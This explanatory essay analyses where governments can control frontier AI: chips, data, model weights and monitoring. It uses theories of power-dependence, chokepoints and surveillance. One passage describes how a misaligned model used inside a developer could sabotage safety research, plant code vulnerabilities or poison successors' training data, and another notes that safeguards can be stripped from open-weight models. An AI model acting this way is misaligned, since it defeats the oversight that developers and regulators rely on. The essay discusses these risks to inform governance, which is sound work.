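# Which controls over AI give governments the most leverage: compute, data, model access or monitoring

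## How AI systems are made and used, and where they can be controlled

AI governance is the set of laws, norms and institutions that governments and others use to try to steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate concerns general-purpose models, which can write text and computer code, interpret images and operate software. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

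A government, regulator or international body can try to govern an AI model through the chips it runs on, the data it learns from, access to the finished model, or the right to monitor what developers and users do. Each approach needs a control point, a place in the making or use of the system where the overseer can observe, permit, refuse or compel an activity. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), mapping these points is useful because policymakers who know the actors at each stage can intervene at the stage that suits their purpose.

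### From the chip factory to the customer

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training program sets the weights by feeding the network examples, checking its output, and adjusting the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms and compute. Algorithms are the methods and code that determine which operations the computer performs on the data. Compute is both the processing and the specialised chips that do it. Skilled people have to combine these inputs. Their skills and the algorithms matter a great deal, but both spread through papers, code and hiring, which makes them hard to oversee.

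Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and only a handful of companies make their sale possible. An overseer at this stage would want to control that sale. Developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to render images, and on similar chips made specially for AI. Nvidia, AMD and Google design most of these chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the advanced ones, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 per cent, TSMC's share of advanced chipmaking at about 90 per cent and ASML's share of the machines at 100 per cent. The works they cite for market concentration date from 2021 and 2022, so the exact shares may have changed.

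The finished chips go into data centres, where thousands of them work together. Google, Meta and Amazon own their data centres. In 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, most other developers rented computing from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. A cloud company bills by use, so it already measures how much processing each customer consumes. It can also cut a customer off at once, whereas a chip seller has no such control over chips it has shipped. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that one company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out computing, owns YouTube's video archive, trains its own models and sells applications built on them.

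Data comes from many more sources. Developers collect text, images and audio from across the internet, pay workers on crowdsourcing platforms, and buy labelled material from specialists such as Scale AI and Mercor. They then clean the collection, which can include removing duplicates, private information and dangerous technical knowledge. They also use existing models to generate synthetic data, which imitates real examples. A web page is still available to other companies after one has copied it, so the original holder can seldom keep others away from it for long. However, only the developer knows what went into the final collection.

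Training then happens in two steps. In pre-training, the developer runs all the data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts. In post-training, the developer refines the result with smaller, selected datasets and rewards for good answers, which takes less compute and more human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

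The unit for counting training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with decimals. A count of FLOP is a total, like kilometres driven, and should not be confused with a chip's speed in operations per second. The numbers are hard to picture. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose that a chip gets through 10^15 operations a second, a round figure chosen for ease. Then:

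10^26 operations ÷ 10^15 operations per second = 10^11 seconds

One chip would take a little over 3,000 years to finish the training. Ten thousand such chips, working in parallel with no failures or delays, would finish in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Training at this scale therefore needs a large building, a lot of electricity and a large order of chips, all of which outsiders can notice.

Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it without repeating the training, so the file holds most of the value of the developer's work, and it is far easier to move than the data centre that produced it. The developer holds the file, often on a cloud company's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it cited research suggesting that AI data centres might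 not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without the file by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation.

Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. A single answer takes a minute fraction of the compute that training took, but popular services produce answers for enormous numbers of people, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already used most AI compute. Since then, developers have also made models more capable by letting them work through more intermediate steps before answering, which increases the compute each answer takes. Compute therefore matters after training as well as during it, but someone who could never afford to train a frontier model may well be able to run one.

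A model's first user is usually its developer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this stage, starts from the expectation that companies will use their most advanced future systems internally before anyone else has them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, focus on models that do "privileged tasks" internally: AI research, generating training data, testing other models, and maintaining the systems on which development runs. They include models that the public can also buy, because the risk comes from what a model can access inside the company. Internal use is already well established. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's own development, and reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from a preview version. Outsiders know this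 because Anthropic chose to publish it. At this stage the developer has the model and the logs of what it did, and employs the staff who could explain them.

The next stage is release, when a company chooses how much access to give. It can offer only a chat application, or it can offer an API, a connection through which a customer's own software sends requests to the model. It may also let customers use the API to fine-tune the model, which means training it further for their own purposes. In all these cases the weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents. Every request passes through those machines, so the developer can log, filter or refuse requests, close accounts, and fix faults for all users at once.

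A company can also release an open-weight model, publishing the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with R1. ("Open source" is a stricter label, since it normally implies that the training code is public and the licence is permissive.) Open-weight release lets researchers study a model closely and lets people with little money adapt it, for instance to a minority language. But the developer loses control of the model, because users can remove the safeguards and refuse updates. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users but does not remove copies on private computers.

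Another company often stands between the developer and the user. A retailer, for example, may build a customer-service chatbot on a model it reaches through an API. The retailer knows what the chatbot is for, the developer sees the requests, and only the user knows what they intend to do with the answer. That intent matters because the harm in an output often depends on its context. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Curl and Rozenshtein cite, go further and argue that safety is not a property of models at all. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, there may be no record of its use outside that machine.

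### Four goals

Overseers want quite different things from this chain, and a control that works well for one purpose can be useless for another.

The most familiar goal of AI controls is to limit who can build frontier models. US export rules of October 2022 banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment for making those chips. Such controls succeed if they stop a particular country or company from getting a model of a certain capability, or delay it. A government typically cannot inspect or command the developer it wants to limit, so it restricts what that developer has to buy. The drawback is that a chip restriction holds back medical research and climate modelling along with weapons work.

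Preventing misuse by users means controlling a model that already exists and that most people use harmlessly. A few users want help breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI for cyberattacks. The evidence is thinner for biological weapons, but in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make them. The overseer needs to be selective, because a laboratory and an attacker may send similar requests to the same model on the same chips, and a control that stops both also blocks legitimate work.

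A third goal is to catch dangerous model behaviour inside a developer, where the threat doesn't come from a malicious customer. A model doing research inside the company might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend, or an attacker might have compromised it. According to Charnock and colleagues, such a model could manipulate safety research, plant vulnerabilities in code, or poison the training data of its successors. All of this can happen before release, so rules that apply only from release come too late to prevent it. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how developers use their models. On Charnock and colleagues' reading, neither specifies which facts about internal use a developer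 must disclose.

The last goal is holding states to an agreement. Suppose two governments agree to keep training runs below some size. Each can regulate its own companies but not the other's, and each has a motive to cheat if it thinks the other is cheating. Success means that each side can detect a serious violation early enough to respond. Curl and Rozenshtein note that cooperation in other fields, including nuclear non-proliferation, required a means of verification, and that researchers have proposed chip components that would reveal large training runs. More research is needed to determine whether those proposals are technically feasible.

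### What makes a control decisive

*Governance Targets*, a chapter of an online course text, gives three criteria for a good place to intervene: the overseer can measure the target, has a concrete way to influence it, and by doing so affects something fundamental about capabilities or risks. Compute meets these criteria well, and Sastry and colleagues make a similar case for it because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable, and produced by a concentrated supply chain. But meeting the criteria shows only that an overseer can exert some control, not that the control will achieve a particular goal. The same chapter concedes that people can often run a trained model on much less compute than its training took, which makes it hard to control existing models through chips. Tort lawyers use another test, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. That is a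 sensible way to share out burdens, but the party that can prevent harm most cheaply may not be able to prevent enough of it.

"Decisive" needs a stricter meaning, tied to a stated goal. A control is decisive for a goal if it is sufficient to secure the outcome, or if it is necessary, meaning that no other control can secure the outcome without it. A necessary control may not be sufficient, so something else may be needed too.

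Suppose a building has one door, with a camera on it. A good lock is sufficient to keep strangers out, which the camera alone cannot do. If the owner wants to know who came in last night, the camera is sufficient and the lock doesn't help. The lock also doesn't help to stop an unknown member of staff from stealing equipment, because staff have keys. The camera is necessary if there is no other way to identify the thief, but it is not sufficient, because someone with the authority to act must also watch the recording.

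Under this definition, two controls can both be decisive for the same goal if each is necessary and only the pair is sufficient. A goal may also have no decisive control if several partial measures can substitute for one another and none is sufficient alone. A control that is neither sufficient nor necessary can still be worth having if it raises costs or causes delay. Whether a control is sufficient depends on how demanding the goal is. A measure that delays a rival by two years is sufficient if the overseer wanted a two-year delay, but not if the overseer wanted a permanent lead.

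Whether a control is sufficient also depends on conditions that the overseer may not be able to change. If people gain another route to AI, existing access restrictions are no longer enough to keep unauthorized users out, and existing monitoring no longer shows every user, even though both still work as before. That route might be a chip supplier in another country, a published set of weights, or a student model that learned from a closed one.

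## Power through resources: when others' need gives control

Once people can buy chips from a foreign supplier or download published weights, they no longer need what the overseer holds, and the control stops working. The standard sociological account of power that rests on need is Richard Emerson's. His *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) objects to treating power as something a person simply has. The same person may dominate one colleague and take orders from another, so "X has power" is empty unless we specify over whom.

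Emerson treated power as a property of the relation between two actors, A and B, either of whom can be a person or a group. B depends on A when A can help or hinder B in getting something B wants. This dependence rises with how much B wants the thing and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. For example, an employee with another job offer nearby depends less on the current employer than one whose only other offer means a long commute.

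A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. Emerson's central claim is that this power equals B's dependence:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The same holds with the letters swapped, and the difference between the two quantities is one side's power advantage. If both sides depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each still has power over the other. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, give the example of General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not easily get car bodies in volume from anyone else, and Fisher had no other buyer of that size, so each had a lot of power over the other.

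On this definition, power is a potential, and nobody will see it if A never asks B for anything B would rather refuse. A can also ask for something different in kind from what it provides. In Emerson's example, one person depends on another for love and respect, and the other draws them into crime. Similarly, a government that can block a sale, as with chip exports, usually wants the buyer to change its conduct rather than offer a better price.

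Emerson specified only whether each factor raises or lowers power. He thought experiments should determine exactly how the factors combine, so nobody can calculate an amount of power from his theory alone.

### Four ways out of dependence

Emerson argued that an unequal relation is unstable because it tempts the stronger party, A, to use its advantage, which gives the weaker party, B, a reason to change the relation. Each party depends more on the other the more it wants what the other controls and the harder that is to get elsewhere. B can therefore try to change four things, two for each party.

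B can become less dependent by wanting the resource less or by finding another source. For example, a child whose only playmate has become a bully may lose interest in playing. Emerson also imagined a town with only one lender, where everyone who wanted to build a house would welcome a second.

The builders can also form a coalition and deal with the lender as one borrower. The lender then has no other customers to turn to, so it depends on them more. Emerson distinguished this from finding another source, because builders who lend to each other reduce the lender's power over them, while builders who bargain together increase their own power over the lender. He read Marx's call to the workers of the world as a call for such a coalition.

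Finally, B can give the stronger party something it comes to need. Emerson mainly meant status, because prestige is easy to give and many people value it highly, but money also works. Groups keep their most valuable members this way, since those members could most easily leave.

Emerson distinguished these four from what he called cost reduction, in which B finds a less painful way to comply. For example, a factory might become more efficient to survive the low prices a customer demands. The factory is better off, but it needs the customer as much as before and remains exposed to the next demand.

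The theory does not predict which of the four B will choose, which depends on the case. Emerson reported support from two experiments on groups. Members conformed more when they wanted more from the group and less when other groups accepted them, and weak members formed coalitions to control strong ones. He summarized these results in a few lines without the data, and people in small groups differ greatly from companies and states.

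### Which resources create dependence

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) applied the idea to organisations, and this approach became known as resource dependence theory. Jaquette’s university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, summarise their view that one organisation depends heavily on another when the resource is important, the other organisation can decide who gets it and how they use it, and there are few alternatives.

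A resource's importance to an organisation has two parts. The first is magnitude, the resource's share of everything the organisation buys or sells. Steel is a larger share for a carmaker than for a computer maker. The second is criticality, whether the organisation could keep going without the resource. A resource can be critical even when its share is small. Electricity may be a small item in an office's budget, but the office closes without it.

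Power through a resource requires discretion over who receives it, a condition that Emerson's formula leaves implicit. Jaquette again uses electricity as the example. Every organisation needs electricity, and most can't quickly get it from another supplier, yet the electricity company has little power over its customers because it cannot simply refuse to sell. A company can own a vital resource while somebody else decides who receives it. This is usually the situation when a government wants to use a company's product as a control.

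Pfeffer and Salancik also listed the tactics organisations use to manage dependence. Davis and Cobb rank these tactics by how much they constrain the organisation, and summarise the theory as advice to managers to choose the least constraining one that works. Keeping several suppliers is the least constraining. Joining a trade association, forming an alliance and offering the supplier a seat on the board each constrain the organisation a little more, and buying the supplier outright constrains it the most.

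The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Other publications had cited the book 3,334 times by July 2008, but Davis and Cobb point out that its studies of mergers and shared directors compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for the firms in them. For example, competitors appeared to share directors more often in concentrated industries, although American law had forbidden them to do so since 1914. The result probably came from categories so broad that they grouped firms that didn't compete, such as a "chemicals" industry that included both the drug company Merck and the paint maker Sherwin-Williams. *More than a Metaphor* (2013), a review, addresses the complaint that the theory has become little more than an appealing metaphor. It seems safest to use the three conditions as questions to ask about a resource, not as a measure of power.

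### One buyer, one supplier and a workshop

Some invented numbers show how the parts fit together. A factory needs one special part each year. With the part it earns 100 before paying for it, and without the part it stands idle and earns nothing. The only supplier charges 60. The factory is therefore better off by 40 a year for dealing with the supplier, and it will put up with any further demand that costs it less than this:

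100 − 60 = 40

The supplier might demand to see the factory's accounts, or demand that the factory refuse to serve one of the supplier's rivals. In Emerson's terms, 40 is the amount of resistance the supplier can overcome.

Two more suppliers then enter the market, and competition brings the price down to 25. If one supplier now attaches a demand to the sale, the factory can switch to another by spending, say, 2 on new fittings. The supplier's power has fallen from 40 to 2, though the factory needs the part as much as before.

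This assumes that the other suppliers have parts to spare and are free to sell them. If all three agree to impose the same demand, or if one government can order them to, the factory can't avoid it by switching suppliers and would accept a demand costing up to 75 (100 − 25). Leverage therefore depends on how many suppliers can act independently rather than on the total number.

Suppose the factory that buys from the single supplier at 60 could instead build a workshop to make the part itself. The workshop would cost 50 to set up and take a year to build, and each part would then cost 70 to make. As long as the supplier just charges 60, building the workshop would waste money.

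Then the supplier uses its power and attaches a demand that costs the factory 35 a year. The factory gives in, because the total burden of 95 still leaves it with 5. However, a home-made part would now save it 25 a year (95 − 70), so the workshop would pay for itself after two years of use. Once the factory has built it, the most the supplier can demand on top of its price is 10:

70 − 60 = 10

Withdrawing the demand won't restore the other 30, because the factory has already paid for the workshop. And if the factory learns with practice to make the part for less than 60, it will stop buying altogether.

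A more patient supplier could have kept its position. Spread over ten years, the workshop adds 5 a year to the 70, so the factory has no reason to build it while the supplier's price and demands together cost less than 75. At a price of 60, the supplier could have made demands costing the factory nearly 15 for a long time. It could have made demands costing nearly 40 instead, but only for a short time.

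Fear of being cut off may be enough to make the factory build the workshop. If it expects the supplier to cut it off in two of the next ten years, the workshop would earn it 30 in each of those years (100 − 70), or 60 in all, for an outlay of 50. The factory may expect this even if the supplier has only cut off another customer. Large buyers can respond better because they can survive the wait. Scott and Davis, in a textbook on organisations, list growth among the simplest ways to reduce dependence, and quote Pfeffer and Salancik's remark that large organisations have more time to recognise threats and adapt to them.

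### Useless monopolies and vital goods

A monopoly on something nobody needs gives no power. If the part saved the factory only 3 a year, even a monopoly supplier could get at most 3 out of it in price and demands together. So an argument about leverage needs to show both a supplier's market share, such as one company's share of chipmaking or of lithography machines, and what buyers would lose by going without the product.

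By contrast, a vital good gives each seller little power when there are many sellers. People die without food, but a grocer in a town with twenty grocers cannot make customers vote a certain way. Emerson thought that scarcity often explains what people take for importance. He asked whether a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find, and he leaned towards the second explanation.

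Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, give the example of oil, which states need badly but which has enough sellers on the international market that there is no single point of control. Emerson's theory fits both cases, since each lacks one of the two factors that dependence requires. But a buyer with many sellers can still be dependent if it has to go through the same place to reach any of them.

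### Chokepoints and panopticons

International banking has thousands of sellers but depends on one dominant intermediary for an essential step. Banks arrange payments to each other through messages carried by SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did by 2016. Each bank that joined made the network more useful to the others, so leaving became less attractive.

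Farrell and Newman call such a heavily connected point a hub. They argue that companies build hubs to save money, and that states later discover they can also use hubs to coerce others. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

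Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways of doing this. In the first, the chokepoint effect, a state with authority over the hub cuts others off from it or penalises them for using it. In 2010, nineteen Iranian banks and twenty-five other institutions relied on SWIFT. In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT itself for serving Iranian institutions. The European Union banned such services in March, and SWIFT disconnected the banks. Iran's foreign minister later made lifting the ban a priority in the nuclear negotiations. The disconnection clearly hurt, but it reinforced existing sanctions, so the case cannot show how much it would have achieved alone.

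The panopticon effect takes its name from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer could watch everyone. A state using it lets the traffic on a network continue and reads it. In 1992 SWIFT refused a request for its records from an international body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records, and SWIFT, which kept a copy at a data centre in Virginia, complied. The Treasury used the data to trace how terrorist groups moved money, including payments between other countries, which it could not have learned about from American banks alone.

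To use either effect, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can exploit it. Wealth or a large market is not enough. Farrell and Newman give the example of the internet, where much of the traffic passes through American companies. The US government had legal powers to collect records from those companies and did so on a large scale. It had far fewer powers to make them cut people off, because it had committed itself to leaving online business mostly alone. SWIFT was based in Europe, but the European Union had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office and acted only when its members agreed unanimously under American pressure.

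Events in 2018 complicate this account. The United States abandoned the nuclear agreement and threatened to reimpose the ban, the European Union resisted, and SWIFT disconnected key Iranian institutions anyway. Farrell and Newman had thought Washington might struggle to act alone against concerted European opposition. SWIFT said it was protecting the stability of the financial system, but had good reason to fear American sanctions on itself. A hub can evidently depend on more than one government, and the government where it is legally based does not always get its way.

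The affected governments responded much as the factory did, by looking for alternatives. Germany's foreign minister raised the idea of separate European payment channels. Russia was reportedly interested in a payment system with no central authority. After Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers, China's government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers. But while a factory can build a workshop by itself, a new payment network is of little use until many banks move to it together. Farrell and Newman therefore expected hubs to erode slowly. They thought faster change would most likely come from America's allies leaving, since they are the ones able to set up an alternative.

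### Who sets the terms

Dependence theory assumes that A already holds something B wants. It explains little about how A came to hold it or who decided what A may ask in return. Those facts can matter more than B's need. An electricity company's customers need its product and have few alternatives, but the company can't order them about because the law requires it to supply them.

Minerals are harder for dependence theory to explain. Nelson (2025), in *RARE/EARTH*, recalls Albert Hirschman's argument in the 1940s that dependence on trade can become political leverage, and applies it to the metals in AI hardware. The Democratic Republic of Congo has cobalt mines that the industry needs, which should give it leverage, but Nelson describes it as both indispensable and marginal. Dependence theory explains part of this well, because China controls 90 per cent of cobalt refining and the hub therefore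 lies further along the supply chain. But Nelson also observes that wealthy countries export the governance standards along with the more valuable technology. Dependence theory cannot explain why those countries write the rules of exchange, because it takes the rules as given.

Emerson answered that rules also come from dependence. He treated a group's norms as the demands of a coalition. A university dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would back the demand, but they would side with the lecturer if the dean told the lecturer to polish the dean's car. On this view, authority is power that a coalition both supports and limits. The electricity company obeys the law because it faces a coalition of everyone who needs electricity, acting through a state that the company can't do without.

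This reply is useful because an analyst can use it to look for the coalition behind a rule and ask what its members could withhold. But it works best in hindsight. Emerson did not explain why some coalitions form and others don't, so the theory explains the dean's authority more easily than it would have predicted it. The theory also covers force only if dependence is defined very broadly. One can say that a company's directors "depend" on the government for their liberty because it can imprison them, but in that sense the word covers almost any kind of power.

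A government that tries to control a buyer through a company needs the buyer to depend on the company and the company to depend on the government. Its control fails if either dependence is weak. The buyer may find another supplier, or the government may need the company's products so much that it cannot risk giving the company orders. States may come to need AI firms' products this much.

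## Power through information: what an overseer gains by seeing

A government that needs a company's products may also need the company to explain what it is doing. The French sociologist Michel Crozier studied this need for information in the 1950s and found that it can give junior staff power over their superiors.

His best-known case comes from France's state tobacco factories. Written rules fixed each worker's tasks and jobs went by seniority, so supervisors had little to reward or threaten anyone with. Machine breakdowns were the exception. Nobody could predict them, and only the maintenance workers knew how to repair the machines. The production workers had to make up the lost output, and their supervisors couldn't tell whether a repair needed an hour or a morning. To keep it that way, the maintenance workers taught each other by word of mouth, and the written instructions for the machines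 had disappeared from the factories.

Crozier generalized from this in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964). Where almost everything is predictable, whoever controls a remaining source of uncertainty has power over the people it affects. The rarer such sources are, the more power each gives. Adding rules therefore gave the maintenance workers more power, as long as no rule could describe their own job.

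Emerson's theory explains part of this, since the production workers needed repairs and had nowhere else to get them. But the repairs were scarce only because other people didn't know how to do them, and a good manual might have changed that. A supervisor who could tell a slow repair from a difficult one would have had much more bargaining power, even with no new authority over the workers.

Crozier based his model on two organisations, the factories and a Paris office that processed postal cheques, and he warned that the data were specifically French. Critics have accused him of treating people as selfish schemers. Musselin (2024), in *Michel Crozier*, replies that Crozier's "strategy" is an analyst's reconstruction of why a person's behaviour makes sense, and that the person seldom plans it consciously. This answers the complaint about motives but makes the theory harder to test, because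 a clever analyst can find a sensible strategy behind almost any behaviour.

In the cheque office, the managers lacked information. Decisions had moved up to people so far from the work that nobody affected could put pressure on them. According to Crozier, these people therefore had no first-hand knowledge of the problems, while the staff who did had no authority to try anything new. Musselin notes that those staff also had no interest in passing on what they knew. When a rule failed, managers wrote a more detailed one. Crozier defined a bureaucratic organisation as one that cannot correct its behaviour by learning from its errors, and he thought such organisations changed mainly in crises.

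An overseer may not learn much by asking people directly. *Actors and Systems* (Crozier and Friedberg, 1980) describes a survey of six Parisian insurance companies between 1956 and 1958. The policy writers, who ranked highest, were the most likely to find their work interesting and the most likely to complain about their situation. Staff at the bottom tended to find the work dull but said they were satisfied, despite very low salaries. Crozier and Friedberg interpreted these answers as bargaining. Senior staff could safely complain, and used the importance of their work to argue for better conditions. Junior staff felt too exposed to do that, so they stressed their loyalty and asked for more interesting work. Low expectations could produce the same pattern, but an overseer who relies on what people report should still consider what they stand to gain from their answers.

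### Reach and its price

A government overseeing a whole country has the cheque office's problem on a larger scale. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two meanings of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory.

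Mann imagines a Red Queen who can have anyone beheaded if she can catch them. Many historical emperors likewise had almost no formal limits on their power, but a subject who stayed out of sight was fairly safe. A modern democracy can't execute its critics, but it taxes income at source, keeps records on everyone and can enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day.

A state can have despotic power without infrastructural power, or the reverse. Mann classed medieval European states as low on both, ancient Rome as high only on despotic power, and capitalist democracies as high only on infrastructural power. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended to be high on both, but he thought they had probably given up some infrastructural power to gain despotic power, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. In AI governance, a ruler with despotic power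 could ban large training runs by decree, but would need infrastructural power to find out who was still doing them.

Infrastructural power takes roads, staff and money as well as information. But several of the techniques that Mann says extended it, such as writing, coinage, and standard weights and measures, are ways of recording and comparing things. States rarely keep these techniques to themselves. In Mesopotamia, scribes at temple storehouses used early writing to record who owned what and who owed what to the community, and the first empires relied on it. Once simpler scripts arrived, traders and village priests also took up writing, which strengthened the empires' rivals. Techniques have also moved from companies to states. The Soviet state's surveillance and accounting resembled methods that capitalist companies had pioneered. AI developers can see far more of what their users do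 than governments can, but Mann's history suggests that this advantage may not last.

Mann also observed that capitalist democracies are strong in relation to individuals and weaker groups, but feeble in relation to dominant ones. This is a reason to doubt that monitoring will restrain large companies, since a state may know far more about a company's customers than about the company itself.

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) examines how states change a society so that they can see it. Officials in a capital can't learn every local custom, so they simplify by requiring permanent surnames, replacing local measures with standard ones, and mapping land by owner. Scott calls the result legibility, meaning that a society has become uniform enough for an outsider to understand.

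His opening example is German scientific forestry, which began in the eighteenth century. To estimate how much timber a forest would yield, foresters counted trees by size and ignored almost everything else that grew there. They then planted new forests that were easier to count, with a single species in straight rows. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones often did badly, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that helped keep the soil fertile. The foresters overlooked the soil because their records left it out, not because experts hid what they knew, as in Crozier's factory.

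People also adapt to whatever officials record. Scott describes a French tax on doors and windows, which officials could count from outside to estimate the size of a house. Owners responded by building houses with fewer openings, and country people lived with less light and air for generations.

Scott thought measurement led to the great disasters only when combined with excessive confidence in planning, an authoritarian state, and a society too weak to resist, and he didn't conclude that states should stop measuring. But his argument suggests a weakness in any AI rule that relies on a single number, such as the amount of compute used in training. While officials check that number, developers can make models more capable in ways the number doesn't measure.

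### Detectors and effectors

Christopher Hood's *The Tools of Government* (1983) treats government as a control system, like central heating. A government uses detectors to take in information, as a heating system uses a thermometer, and effectors to change behaviour, as a heating system uses a boiler to change the temperature. A control system also needs a setting to determine which readings call for action.

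Hood traced all of these tools to four basic resources. Nodality means being at the centre of an information network. Authority is the legal power to demand, forbid and permit. Treasure is money, or anything else a government can exchange. Organisation is the government's own staff, buildings and equipment. A government can use each resource to find things out or to change what people do.

| Resource | Use as a detector | Use as an effector |
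|---|---|---|
| Nodality | Reading the press, receiving complaints | Publishing advice and warnings |
| Authority | Requiring companies to file reports | Banning or licensing an activity |
| Treasure | Paying for information | Paying subsidies, refusing to buy |
| Organisation | Sending inspectors, installing sensors | Seizing goods, closing a site |

A government can use its legal authority to make a company report its large training runs or to forbid them, but only the ban limits what the company may train.

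Hood's terms clarify what monitoring can achieve. An overseer who wants to change people's behavior needs an effector. Most goals also require the effector to stop some people and spare others, and the overseer needs a detector to tell them apart.

Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 customers, and 10 of them are preparing attacks. The company can close accounts but can't see what anyone is doing. If it closes 10 accounts at random, it will on average catch a tenth of one attacker. If it closes them all, it stops every attacker and loses 990 harmless customers. Now suppose that it gets a detector that flags 90 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of everyone else:

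10 × 0.90 = 9 attackers

990 × 0.01 = 9.9 harmless customers

If the company closes the 19 or so flagged accounts, it stops nearly all the attackers and loses about 10 harmless customers. The detector has made closing accounts a usable control, even though slightly more than half of the customers cut off have done nothing wrong.

A government needs less information when a control treats everyone alike. If it bans all exports of a product to a country, it doesn't have to work out which buyers there are dangerous, though it still has to know where the product ends up.

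Suppose an overseer can see what people are doing but has no means of acting on it. Those people still have the same options and gain just as much from each, so they will behave as before unless someone else acts on the information or being watched is enough to change their behavior.

### Whether being watched is enough

Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (1975) gives the classic account of how observation alone could control people. It describes Bentham's panopticon, the prison design after which Farrell and Newman named the panopticon effect in economic networks. Each prisoner sits in a lit cell facing a central tower and can't tell whether the guard is looking, so he behaves as if the guard always is, even if the tower is empty. Foucault thought that people in this position come to discipline themselves, and that schools, factories, hospitals and barracks used the same principle.

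In Crozier and Friedberg's terms, the guard controls an artificial uncertainty, meaning one that arises from an organisation's own arrangements, such as its information channels, rather than from technology or markets. Only the maintenance workers had some idea when a broken machine would run again. Similarly, the prisoner has to guess whether the guard is looking. An inspector who visits without warning gains the same advantage.

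But the prisoner also has a reason to care, because the prison can punish him. The prison has this effector even on days when nobody uses it. Crozier made a similar point about modern organisations, which keep direct coercion in reserve, where people take it into account even if they rarely see it.

Suppose a company can save 10 by skipping a safety test, the fine for skipping it is 50, and an inspector checks one test in four. The expected fine is then more than the saving, so the company does the test:

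0.25 × 50 = 12.5

If the regulator fines only half of the offenders it finds, the expected fine falls to 6.25 and the company skips the test. The regulator could fix this by inspecting more often. But if it never fines anyone, the expected fine is zero however many inspectors it sends.

The effector can belong to someone other than the overseer. After a bad inspection report, customers may leave the company, employees may resign, and a court may accept the report as evidence. An overseer with no power to punish can therefore influence conduct by publishing what it finds. In Hood's scheme, publishing is itself an effector that works through nodality.

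Critics of Foucault have doubted that people are so easy to train. Foucault relied heavily on plans and regulations, which show what the designers hoped for, and Bentham never got his prison built. Michel de Certeau, in *The Practice of Everyday Life* (1980), argued that ordinary people constantly find ways to bend the systems imposed on them. Crozier gives the example of French public employees who sometimes protested by following every rule to the letter. This paralysed the work, but an observer checking for disobedience would have found none.

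Research on security cameras suggests that watching reduces crime, but only to a limited extent. Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas reviewed forty years of studies in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019) and found about 13 per cent less crime in places with cameras than in comparison places. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no clear effect on violent crime. Cameras also reduced crime more where staff actively watched the screens. This is roughly what we would expect if cameras mainly deter people who weigh the risks and think somebody will respond. Few of the studies placed cameras at random, so other differences between the places may explain part of the result.

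Monitoring alone can therefore change how people behave, but only if they know they are being watched and care about the possible consequences. Even then, they may move the activity where the observer can't see it.

### Withholding and watching

Compute, data and weights are resources, and whoever holds a resource may be able to withhold it. Refusing to supply chips works even if the supplier doesn't know what the buyer would have done with them. Monitoring produces information that guides the use of some other power. A company can carry on as before if an inspector stops visiting, whereas a buyer whose supplier stops delivering must go without or look elsewhere.

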